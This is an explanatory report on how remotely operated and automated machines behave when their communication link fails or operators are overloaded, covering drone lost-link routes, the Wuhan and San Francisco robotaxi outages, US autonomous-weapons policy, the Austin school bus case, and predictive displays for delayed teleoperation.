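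Thompson's team, working for the FAA, tested how much time controllers need in this situation. Ten active controllers managed simulated traffic above 24,000 feet in part of the airspace run by the Oakland control centre in California. The unmanned aircraft were a turboprop that cruised at 214 knots and a small jet that cruised at 330 knots. Each controller worked alone, although many centres provide an assistant.

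The researchers varied two delays. The first ran from when the drone transmitted code 7400 until the controller learned its planned route, and lasted one or four minutes. The second ran from then until the drone first turned off its original route, and lasted two or four minutes. The controllers received the route on paper from a manager, automatically on their screens, or by voice from the drone's pilot. During the simulation they rated their workload every three minutes, and after each scenario they answered questions about safety, efficiency and how well they understood the situation.

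The controllers said they could wait up to four minutes for the route, though they preferred one minute. They wanted at least four minutes between receiving it and the drone's first turn, and more if possible. When they had only two minutes, they often hadn't entered the new route into the system before the drone began to turn. They strongly preferred to receive the route automatically but found paper acceptable.

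Thompson and colleagues recommend that controllers receive the route within two minutes, and that the drone not turn for at least four minutes after that. The evidence for the four-minute figure is stronger because it includes controllers' performance as well as their preferences. However, four minutes was the longest delay tested, so it may still be too short. The two-minute figure is a reasonable compromise between the tested delays of one and four minutes, not a measured limit. The controllers also knew in advance how long they would wait for the route. In a real outage they wouldn't, and might need more time.

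A drone that has lost its link can't detect when the controller receives the route, so it can't time its turn from that moment. Its timer has to start with something on board, such as the switch to code 7400. A drone that followed both recommendations would therefore keep to its original route for six minutes after transmitting the code. In that time the simulated jet would fly 33 nautical miles, or about 61 kilometres. If the controller received the route after four minutes instead of two, only two minutes would remain before the turn, which was too little time for many of the controllers in the simulation.

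Immediate return, a common setting on small drones, would therefore be a poor fallback in busy controlled airspace, because controllers would have no time to clear the way. A drone that first follows its known route is easier to plan for, provided the route stays safe for those six minutes. Operators can also shorten the first delay by giving controllers the lost-link route before take-off. Some flight plans already include parts of this route, such as the point where the drone will divert, but the information isn't standard across control centres.

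### The Wuhan robotaxi outage

An automated car that can't continue its trip should reach a **minimal risk condition**, meaning a stable state such as being parked off the road. The easiest way to stop is to brake in the lane, but this can leave passengers surrounded by moving traffic. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many robotaxis stopped this way in Wuhan, a city in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu.

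Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In an official statement, they confirmed that many Apollo Go cars had stopped in the middle of roads and couldn't move. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported on 1 April that police attributed this to a "system failure" and were still investigating its cause. Police also said that passengers had left the cars safely and no one was injured, according to Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure*, a fuller version of the Reuters report. The widely quoted figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic police officer in a video by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet.

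"System failure" could refer to the link, to Baidu's servers or to the software in the cars. According to several unconfirmed accounts, the link failed. In Wang (2026), *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, passenger Lu Guanggu says his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road. He repeatedly tried to reach customer service, but nobody answered. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue".

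Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told the same outlet that communication between the cars and Baidu's central system had probably broken down. He thought a driving software failure was less likely because so many cars had stopped at once. Other analysts suggested that either a cloud communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop", according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026).

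The simultaneous stops are good evidence of a common cause, but not necessarily of a broken link. A faulty software update or wrong data from a central server could also stop many cars at once while the link still worked. The voice message is more direct evidence of a broken link, since it came from the company's own system, but it may have been a standard announcement for any serious fault. When Wang's article appeared, Baidu had not publicly explained what happened.

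Whatever the cause, stopping in the road didn't put passengers in a low-risk position. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close to the car. His journey, which normally takes about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries, but Wang mentions videos of other vehicles hitting some of the cars from behind.

Zhu argued that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. A car that has lost only its link should be able to do this, because its cameras, sensors and driving computer are on board. If its sensors or driving software have failed, braking in the lane may be the only option. The right fallback therefore depends on which part has failed, and the car has to diagnose this without outside help. Lu said his car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. This suggests that the car could still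 drive and that its software was waiting for outside permission or help, although the original fault may instead have cleared by then.

A fallback that works for one car can also fail when a whole fleet uses it. TechNode reported analysts' concern that the "safe stop" hadn't adequately accounted for the effect of large-scale failures on traffic. Suppose a company has ten recovery crews, and each needs 20 minutes to reach a stranded car and move it. If one car stops, it blocks its lane for 20 minutes. If 100 cars stop at once, the crews need ten rounds, and the last cars block their lanes for more than three hours. The crews would also have to drive through the congestion caused by the stopped cars. Testing a single car wouldn't reveal this problem, so a company also has to test what happens when the whole fleet loses contact.

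Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan and then gradually resumed it. According to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*, regulators stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles throughout mainland China, and companies began to review their systems. "Level 4" cars drive themselves under defined conditions without needing a human to take over.

### Weapons that lose contact

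An armed drone also needs a rule for whether it may still attack after losing its link. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets without a link, but allowed them to complete an attack on a target the operator had chosen before the link failed.

The January 2023 version, which replaced the 2012 text, doesn't contain this clause, but copies of the older text remain online, so the rule is easy to mistake for current policy. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) compares the two versions in detail but doesn't discuss this change, though it criticises the removal of a related phrase about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the department had removed the word "control" from that phrase for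 technical accuracy.

Even without the clause, semi-autonomous weapons may not choose their own targets when they lose contact, because a weapon that did so would by definition have an autonomous mode. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes that the new text requires a review of any weapon with such a mode. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it.

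The new text therefore replaces an explicit design rule with a definition and an approval procedure. The practical difference may be small, because the old rule was only one of the conditions under which a weapon could avoid senior review. A weapon that didn't meet it could still be approved through that review, and both versions allow the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review for urgent military need. But designers could read in the old clause what had to happen when communications failed, whereas they now have to work it out from several provisions.

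One remaining provision covers weapons that can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that their commanders intended. Such a weapon must end the engagement or get further input from its operator. Without a link it can't get that input, so it must end the engagement. This requirement applies only when a weapon can't stay within its limits, so a weapon that loses its link but stays within them could continue under this provision.

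The 2012 clause never covered weapons that select targets by themselves while an operator supervises. The department exempts some of these from senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles and attack only equipment, not people. Scharre points out that the old exemption applied only where people were present at the weapon's location, so that they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version also exempts weapons with nobody nearby, including those that defend uncrewed vehicles, so operators may have to rely on the link alone to stop them.

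The U.S. Department of Defense requires that operators of supervised weapons be able to intervene "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and it lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of such failure. Together, these definitions suggest that a supervised weapon should remain stoppable even when its main link fails. Designers could achieve this with a separate stop channel, or with a weapon that ceases fire by itself when it stops receiving a heartbeat signal, though the directive doesn't explicitly require either. Ceasing fire is also risky, because an enemy could switch off a base's defences by jamming the link just before an attack. This is one reason some militaries want more decisions made on board.

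The policy may already have changed again. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The human in such a system is on the loop, and designers have to decide whether the weapon continues when the monitoring stops. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, apparently a Spanish version of the same report, adds that a presidential memorandum from early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline would have been in early September, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check for a newer version.

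### Reconnecting

When the link recovers, the operator's information about the machine may be out of date. The machine may have moved, changed its route or used up much of its battery. The network may also deliver stored commands all at once if the operator sent them during the outage.

Suppose a delivery robot stops waiting at one kerb and moves to another, where it receives an old command to cross the road. If it obeys, it will cross a road the operator has never looked at.

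To prevent this, the machine and the station can reconnect in a fixed order:

1. The machine reports its full state: its position, its remaining energy, the last command it carried out and the fallback it is following.
2. The machine and the station agree on a new session number. The machine rejects every command with an old number, so stored commands have no effect.
3. The operator reviews the current situation and explicitly takes control. Until then, the machine continues its fallback.

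The system also has to line up the operator's physical controls with the machine's before it returns control. Otherwise, a car on a straight road will swerve if the remote driver's steering wheel is turned to the left.

The machine also shouldn't end its fallback as soon as one message gets through. A drone at the edge of its coverage might lose the link, turn for home and regain contact a few hundred metres later. If it then resumed its mission automatically, it would fly back out of range, and could repeat the cycle until its battery ran out. Designers can prevent this by making the machine slower to resume its mission than to declare the link lost. The drone might declare a loss after 0.6 seconds without a heartbeat, but require ten seconds of steady contact and a command from the operator before it resumes.

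In controlled airspace, the pilot of a drone that regains its link should speak to the controller before leaving the lost-link route. By then the controller may have moved other aircraft off that route and into the airspace where the drone was originally going to fly. After an outage that affects a whole robotaxi fleet, the link may recover for every car within seconds, but the operators still have to review the cars' situations one at a time.

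## When many machines ask a few operators for help

Robotaxi companies have far fewer remote operators than cars, so they rely on most cars needing no help at any given moment. If too many cars need help at once, operators can fall behind even when every link works. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, many Waymo robotaxis needed help at the same time.

### How remote assistance works

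In remote assistance, a distant human answers questions or gives advice, but software in the vehicle does the driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the assistants at the driverless-truck company Aurora to dispatchers who advise human drivers. He was replying to U.S. Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven companies about their remote operators and later published their replies together. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave the most detailed description in Waymo's reply. He rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's agents don't watch any car until it sends a request.

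A request goes through these steps:

1. The car's software encounters an ambiguous situation and sends a question. It may do so even when it could proceed alone, as an extra check.
2. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free agent with the right certification. The agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines.
3. The agent looks at what the car transmits. This view is limited, and the agent hasn't seen what happened on the street beforehand. At Motional, another of the seven companies, agents receive data from the outside cameras and sensors but nothing from the cabin.
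4. The agent replies. Some tasks are simple, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.
5. The car's software follows the advice, delays it or rejects it. In one example from Waymo, a car put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from any car.

McNamara adds that the software resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent answers.

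Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public summary of the letter, gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. McNamara argues that physical distance matters much less than the path through the network, pointing out that the two American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. But distance does matter across the Pacific. Light in a glass fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to cover the 11,000 kilometres between California and the Philippines, which is about half of the extra 100 milliseconds for the centres abroad.

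Both latencies are short compared with the whole exchange, which takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so most of that time must go to assigning the request, looking at the scene and entering an answer.

Two of the companies also allow limited remote driving. Tesla's operators can take direct control as a last resort, taking over at no more than 2 miles per hour and never exceeding 10. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but says it has used it only in training. At 10 miles per hour, a car moves less than 1.5 metres in 300 milliseconds, the delay at which simulator drivers performed measurably worse.

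How much a slow answer matters depends on what the car does while it waits. During many requests, the car keeps driving and making its own decisions, but at a traffic signal that has lost power, it may stand still until a human replies. Waymo explained in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that a car that has asked for confirmation at such a signal waits until an agent handles the request.

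### How many machines can one person serve?

In the early 2000s Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can serve, which they called **fan-out**. It uses the neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long a human needs to get it going again:

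fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one operator can serve ten robots, helping one while the other nine work.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots need help one at a time and that the operator never pauses. The engineer Missy Cummings and her colleagues studied people who supervised several drones, and included the time that drones spend waiting in the calculation. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, hasn't noticed that it needs help, or needs time to understand its situation after switching from a different one. One way to include these waits is to add them to the interaction time. If each robot in the example also waits two minutes, the fan-out drops from ten to 9 / (1 + 2) + 1, or four.

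In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty at any time, or about 43 cars per agent. Waymo doesn't publish how long an agent takes to answer a request, but assuming 30 seconds, the agents could keep up only if the average car needed an answer no more than once every 21 minutes or so.

### A queue for 70 agents

Under the same assumption, 70 agents can clear 140 requests a minute. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, or 40 a minute on average, so the agents could answer about three and a half requests per ride. The fleet would rarely approach this limit on an ordinary day unless its cars needed help very often.

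Sharing agents across the fleet also keeps waits short. If requests arrive at random and some take longer to answer than others, then according to standard queueing formulas, cars wait an average of nine and a half minutes for a single agent who is busy 95 per cent of the time. With a pool of 70 equally busy agents, the average wait is about five seconds, because one of them is usually about to become free.

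Managers get little warning before the pool of operators becomes overloaded. At 95 per cent of capacity, 133 requests arrive each minute and the waits still seem harmless. If requests then rise by 10 per cent, to 146 a minute, they exceed capacity and the queue begins to grow.

Now suppose that a blackout raises the number to 200 requests a minute. The agents clear 140 of them, so the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one waits

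600 / 140 ≈ 4.3 minutes

before an agent even looks at it. If the rate then falls to 100 a minute, the agents reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear it.

Delays can also make the queue grow faster. After four minutes the scene at the intersection has changed, so the agent may need longer to understand it. If each answer takes 45 seconds instead of 30, capacity falls to 93 requests a minute, and the wait after ten minutes rises to more than eleven minutes. Each stopped car can also block others, which then send their own requests.

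### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks a human agent to confirm that the car can go. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement Waymo released three days later, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

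Many cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. Frances Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, described fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars. Waymo told the Commission that 829 of its cars had spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., which means an average of almost two long stops per car.

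The people trying to clear the streets also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. A firefighter could be on hold about a car that was still waiting for an operator's help.

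### Backlog or broken link?

Waymo's backlog explanation is plausible, but the published numbers don't fully account for the backlog. Waymo says its cars ask for help only occasionally, but even if all 7,000 crossings had required an agent's answer, the agents would have received an average of about 11 requests a minute over eleven hours. If all the crossings had happened within a single hour, there would have been 117 requests a minute, still fewer than the 140 that 70 agents could clear at 30 seconds each. If all 829 cars had asked at the same moment, the agents would have finished in about six minutes.

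Something else must therefore have lengthened the delays. Waymo may have had fewer agents in December than in February, or only some of them may have been certified for this task. The agents also had to serve cars in other cities. Some cars may have sent several requests at one signal. Answers may also have taken much longer than 30 seconds, but at 11 requests a minute, each would have had to take more than six minutes to keep 70 people busy.

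A poor mobile connection could have delayed the confirmations. LightSource quoted an email in which a Waymo spokesperson blamed the delays on the scale of the outage "and its impact on local connectivity". Waymo's statement the following day mentioned the backlog but not connectivity. Axios reported that outside experts had also suspected a loss of mobile service. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Axios that remote help "may be more critical to safe operation than we know".

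The two explanations are compatible. If video arrives slowly or a session drops, an agent spends longer on each request, so the pool can answer fewer of them. The blackout may have both increased the number of requests and reduced the agents' capacity. The link can't have failed completely, though, because Waymo directed its cars to pull over and then brought them back to their depots in waves, which it could hardly have done without contact.

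Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raises two further possibilities. The cars may have rejected all the advice the agents could give, or Waymo may have managed its queue badly. Pictures from that night showed robotaxis blocking one another. If car A can't move until car B has left the intersection, but B's request arrived later, agents who answer in order of arrival will try to help A while it is still blocked. An agent who sees each car separately may not notice that B has to go first. Waymo could check this explanation against its logs, which would show when each car sent its request, when an agent answered and when the car moved.

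Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is fair, since each car apparently followed its rule and the trouble came from many cars doing so at once. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and is now refining them to match its current scale.

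Cummings, who had anticipated this problem in earlier work on waiting times, argued that the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The blackout only partly supports Varga and Haidegger's argument that people become the limiting factor once the network is good enough, because the network may not have been good enough that night.

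### Waymo's changes and the regulators' response

Waymo suspended its service on the evening of the blackout. It then began updating its software to give every car information about regional power outages, so that the cars can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders.

The software update should reduce the number of requests. In the example above, Waymo could deal with 200 requests a minute by adding 30 agents to its pool of 70 or by eliminating at least 60 of the requests. Fewer requests also make the cars less dependent on the mobile network. But the software then decides alone in more of the cases that Waymo once considered uncertain enough to check. Whether this is safer depends on how often agents used to correct the software, which Waymo hasn't published.

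Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are and, if needed, brings in more of them, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Withdrawing cars is straightforward before a storm but helps less during a sudden blackout, because the cars already on the road still need answers and some may need help to get out of the way.

The Commission began looking into the stalled cars within days, according to Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). In early January, Waymo was still withholding the number of stalled cars and a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the March hearing, the company apologised and agreed with city officials that it relied too much on first responders to move disabled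 cars. SFCTA's staff have since pressed state and federal regulators to require more data reporting and to tie permits to performance.

The Commission also raised the subject while reviewing a later request from Waymo. According to Huneycutt (2026), who manages the Commission's transportation licensing branch, Commission staff asked for more information, and in May Waymo submitted a supplement that covered rider safety during operational disruptions, among other things.

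Wansley and a co-author had proposed a stricter approach two months before the blackout. They want regulators to require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies, Smart Cities Dive reported. An exercise like this could have shown how quickly the queue grows when hundreds of cars request help at once.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. His staff then sent follow-up questions and received answers throughout March. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* gives these one-way latencies:

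| Company | Usual latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms back | None given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None given |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | None given |
| Zoox | None given | 333 ms |

Markey's staff see the range as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. They compare the figures with the 300 milliseconds often cited for remote driving, but acknowledge that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The comparison has little relevance to a stopped car waiting for a yes or no, because four minutes in a queue matters far more to its operation than an extra tenth of a second.

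Markey had also asked about the queue. He requested the average and worst-case times from a car's request until a human begins to respond, and from the human's instruction until the car carries it out. The figures in the table cover only transmission. Waymo's "matter of seconds" comes closest to an answer, but it is an average over millions of miles, which the blackout would hardly change.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often humans intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, since the software withdraws most requests before anyone answers them. May Mobility said that companies don't measure interventions in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. These figures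 are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

These objections have some merit for ranking the companies' software, because a car that asks too often may be safer than one that asks too rarely. But judging whether a company has enough operators requires the rate of requests at the busiest times, the time per answer and the number of agents. Of these, outsiders know only Waymo's number of agents. Waymo treats the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although its letter gives figures of 70 agents and over 3,000 cars.

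Markey's staff also criticise Waymo for being the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo answers that it trains them on the road rules where its cars operate and reserves the most complex tasks for a team in the United States.

The companies' main defence is that their vehicles stay safe even if no answer comes or the answer is wrong. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if no assistant responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo says a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Zoox says its robotaxis would not act on outdated guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

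The blackout is evidence against a broad version of the first claim. Cars that waited in an intersection may have avoided collisions, but they got in the way of fire trucks, and the later outage in Wuhan stranded passengers in traffic. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane when a human driver would not shouldn't count as Level 4, the category for cars that handle such situations without a human. Markey's staff go further and say the companies' plans to pull over after losing contact prove that the cars depend on timely human help. The plans don't prove this, because a car that can reach a safe place alone needs the link to continue its trip but not to protect its passengers.

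### The school bus in Austin

A wrong answer tested the second claim three weeks after the blackout. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires other drivers to stop when this happens. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

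Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car's software sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went by, the agent answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

No answer would probably have been safer than this one, because the car had already stopped. The link delivered the message, and the software could have rejected it but didn't. The NTSB hasn't explained why. One possible reason is that a car can check some kinds of advice more easily than others. If an agent suggests a path, the software can use its sensors to check whether a cyclist is in the way. But it asks a factual question like this one because it can't answer reliably from its sensor data, so it has little basis for overruling the agent.

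Markey's staff cite the case to question whether the cars ignore dangerous advice, and it does show that Waymo's check on that advice can fail. They also ask whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or received outdated information over a slow link. Both are less likely because the agent worked at one of Waymo's American centres, which have shorter latency than its overseas ones, and the licensing complaint concerns overseas staff. Neither the NTSB nor Waymo has published the delay in this exchange, so the link may still have been temporarily slow.

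Most of the evidence about Waymo and school buses concerns the software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a defect that could make a car stop for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The Austin case looked similar, but the car set off after a human answered its request for help. Fixing the software defect doesn't prevent a human agent from giving a wrong answer.

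Waymo's chief safety officer defended the company's record in January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*. He said the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that none of the incidents under investigation had involved a collision. He also claimed that the cars did better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. But that total isn't a rate, and there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars.

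One wrong answer isn't enough to estimate how often agents make mistakes either, but even a low error rate could matter at this scale. If 70 agents answered 140 questions a minute and got one in a thousand wrong, there would be about eight wrong answers an hour. Most would probably do no harm, such as one about whether a cabin is clean. A company could ask a second agent to confirm an answer that lets a car pass a school bus, but each of those questions would then occupy two agents, and the queue would grow faster in an emergency.

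In early September 2026, the NTSB still described its account as preliminary and had not named a probable cause. It had added another incident, from 25 March, to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

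On 9 November 2026 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a separate inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that it covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the software, though the company says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA plans to determine what caused the later incidents, which could show how many of the cars drove on because of an agent's answer.

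## Prediction, stable force feedback and expiring commands

A robotaxi can wait a few seconds for advice because its own software does the driving. An operator who directly steers a vehicle or guides a robot arm can't wait that long unless the machine can safely stand still. Engineers can help this operator by predicting what the camera would show now, keeping force feedback stable despite the delay, or letting software on the machine correct the operator's input. They can also give each command an expiry time so that the machine doesn't act on an old one.

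### Predictive displays

A **predictive display** shows where the machine should be now, rather than where it was when the camera took the picture. Software at the operator's desk starts from the last reported position, speed and direction. It then replays the commands that the operator has sent since, using a model of how the machine responds, and draws the result. For a vehicle driving straight ahead at a constant speed, the calculation takes one line:

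shift = speed × delay = 4 m/s × 0.4 s = 1.6 m.

This example comes from *Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation* (Prakash, Vignati and colleagues, 2022). The 0.4 seconds is the round-trip delay, because they draw the view from where the car will be when the next command reaches it.

In a bend, the software also has to calculate how far the car has turned. A car with wheelbase L and front wheels at an angle δ follows a circle of radius L / tan δ. The test car had a wheelbase of 1.76 metres, so with its front wheels at 10 degrees the radius is about 10 metres. At 4 metres per second, the car turns about 9 degrees in 0.4 seconds, and the delayed picture doesn't yet show this turn.

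Control engineers call this arrangement a Smith predictor. If the model is exact, operators see the effect of their own commands at once, and the steering loop no longer includes the link delay. For a round-trip delay of half a second, the crossover limit would rise from 2.1 radians per second back to 6.3, its value for a driver in the car. But the model's only input is the operator's commands, so if a gust pushes the car sideways, the operator still learns of it late.

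### From the phantom robot to generated video

*The phantom robot* (Bejczy, Kim and Venema, 1990) describes an early predictive display from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which laid a computer-drawn robot arm over the delayed camera image of the real one. The drawn arm responded to the operator immediately, and the real arm followed after the delay. A later summary, *Predictive Display For Teleoperation With Delay* (Bejczy, Kim and Venema, 1992), adds that the drawing included perspective and lighting to help the operator judge depth.

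In a preliminary experiment with a simple tapping task, the phantom significantly improved performance when the delay was long and the arm was moving freely. A single flat picture doesn't show clearly how far the arm is from an object, so Bejczy and colleagues concluded that general three-dimensional work would need two views or a stereoscopic display.

Prakash's team, at the Politecnico di Milano, tested prediction on a small electric car over 4G. A stereo camera measured the distance to each point in the scene, and software redrew the old picture as it would look from the car's predicted position, rather than drawing a marker on it. Cruise control held the car at 10 km/h while a remote operator steered it along a marked line through two tight bends and a double lane change. The operator practised for 20 minutes with prediction and 20 minutes without, and drove two laps in each condition.

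In the first bend, the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the line was about 0.53 metres without prediction and 0.4 with it. For a driver in the car, it was 0.2. Prediction closed about 40 per cent of the gap between remote and in-car driving, even though the extra distance data made the link about 30 milliseconds slower. The operator also began to turn earlier, as expected when the picture shows the bend closer. These results are encouraging, but they come from one remote operator and very few laps, and the driver in the car was a different person.

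Video-generation models could in principle predict the whole scene, including other traffic. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, tested five publicly available models on simulated driving video. Each model received up to nine frames and generated the next eight, about half a second at 15 frames per second. To keep up with the video, a model could take at most 67 milliseconds per frame. The fastest took 1.3 seconds, and its pictures were far from the real ones. The most accurate took 3.2 seconds per frame, or about 25 seconds to predict half a second of driving.

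All five models were 20 to 60 times too slow, but Khalil and Kwon used them as published, on a single graphics processor, without speeding them up or training them on driving video. They also didn't compare the predictions with repeating the last real frame, so even the best model may not have improved on the delayed picture. No human drove with the predictions. At low resolution, one model's error shrank over the eight frames, apparently because its pictures drifted towards a blurred, generic scene, so a falling error in future tests may not mean that predictions are improving.

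### Where prediction fails

Prediction works best for the machine's movement through empty space. When an arm touches something, the result depends on the object's exact position and stiffness. Unless the software models the object, the predicted "phantom" arm passes straight through a table while the real one presses against it. In 1970, James Black's students took several rounds of moving and waiting to notice that their gripper was stuck against the table. They could have taken even longer if they had been watching a phantom that still moved freely.

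The prediction cannot show objects that the camera has not captured. When the Milan car turned left, new parts of the street should have appeared at the left edge of the picture, but the software filled this area with colours from neighbouring pixels. This is less distracting than a black patch, but the operator may mistake it for empty street. A designer could instead mark the area as unknown.

The movement of other road users causes a similar error. The Milan software shifted everything in the picture according to the car's own motion, as if nothing else were moving. In 0.4 seconds, a pedestrian walks about half a metre and an oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres. The operator therefore sees the oncoming car 5.6 metres farther away than it is, in a picture that otherwise looks up to date.

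The model of the machine can also be wrong. *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023) notes that predictions worsen on slippery roads and in crosswinds. If the model misses a sideways acceleration a, the position error after a delay τ is

error = ½ · a · τ².

If the predicted acceleration is wrong by half a metre per second squared, the predicted position is off by 4 centimetres after 0.4 seconds and by a metre after two seconds. Some predictors use the vehicle's delayed reports instead of a model, but they take time to adjust after a change. Combining the two methods has little benefit, according to *SRPT vs Smith Predictor*. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) reports that wrong predictions also make driving more tiring, because the operator has to deal with a vehicle that doesn't go where the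 display shows it.

### How delayed forces add energy

With force feedback, an operator moves a handle, a remote arm copies the movement, and motors in the handle reproduce the force that the arm encounters. This helps when the arm touches something, which is when pictures are least useful. But a delayed force can mislead the operator and can also make the handle and arm swing back and forth.

Suppose the arm presses on a springy surface that pushes back with one newton for every millimetre of depth. The operator pushes in by one centimetre, at ten centimetres per second, and pulls back at the same speed. Without delay, the hand does 0.050 joules of work on the way in and gets the same amount back on the way out.

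If a round-trip delay of 20 milliseconds is added, the handle moves 2 millimetres in that time, so the force corresponds to an earlier position. On the way in, that position is shallower, so the force is 2 newtons too low and the hand does only 0.032 joules of work. For most of the way out, the earlier position is deeper, so the force is 2 newtons too high. The handle now does 0.066 joules of work on the hand, about twice what the hand put in. The extra energy comes from the handle's motors, not the surface, because they apply each force too late.

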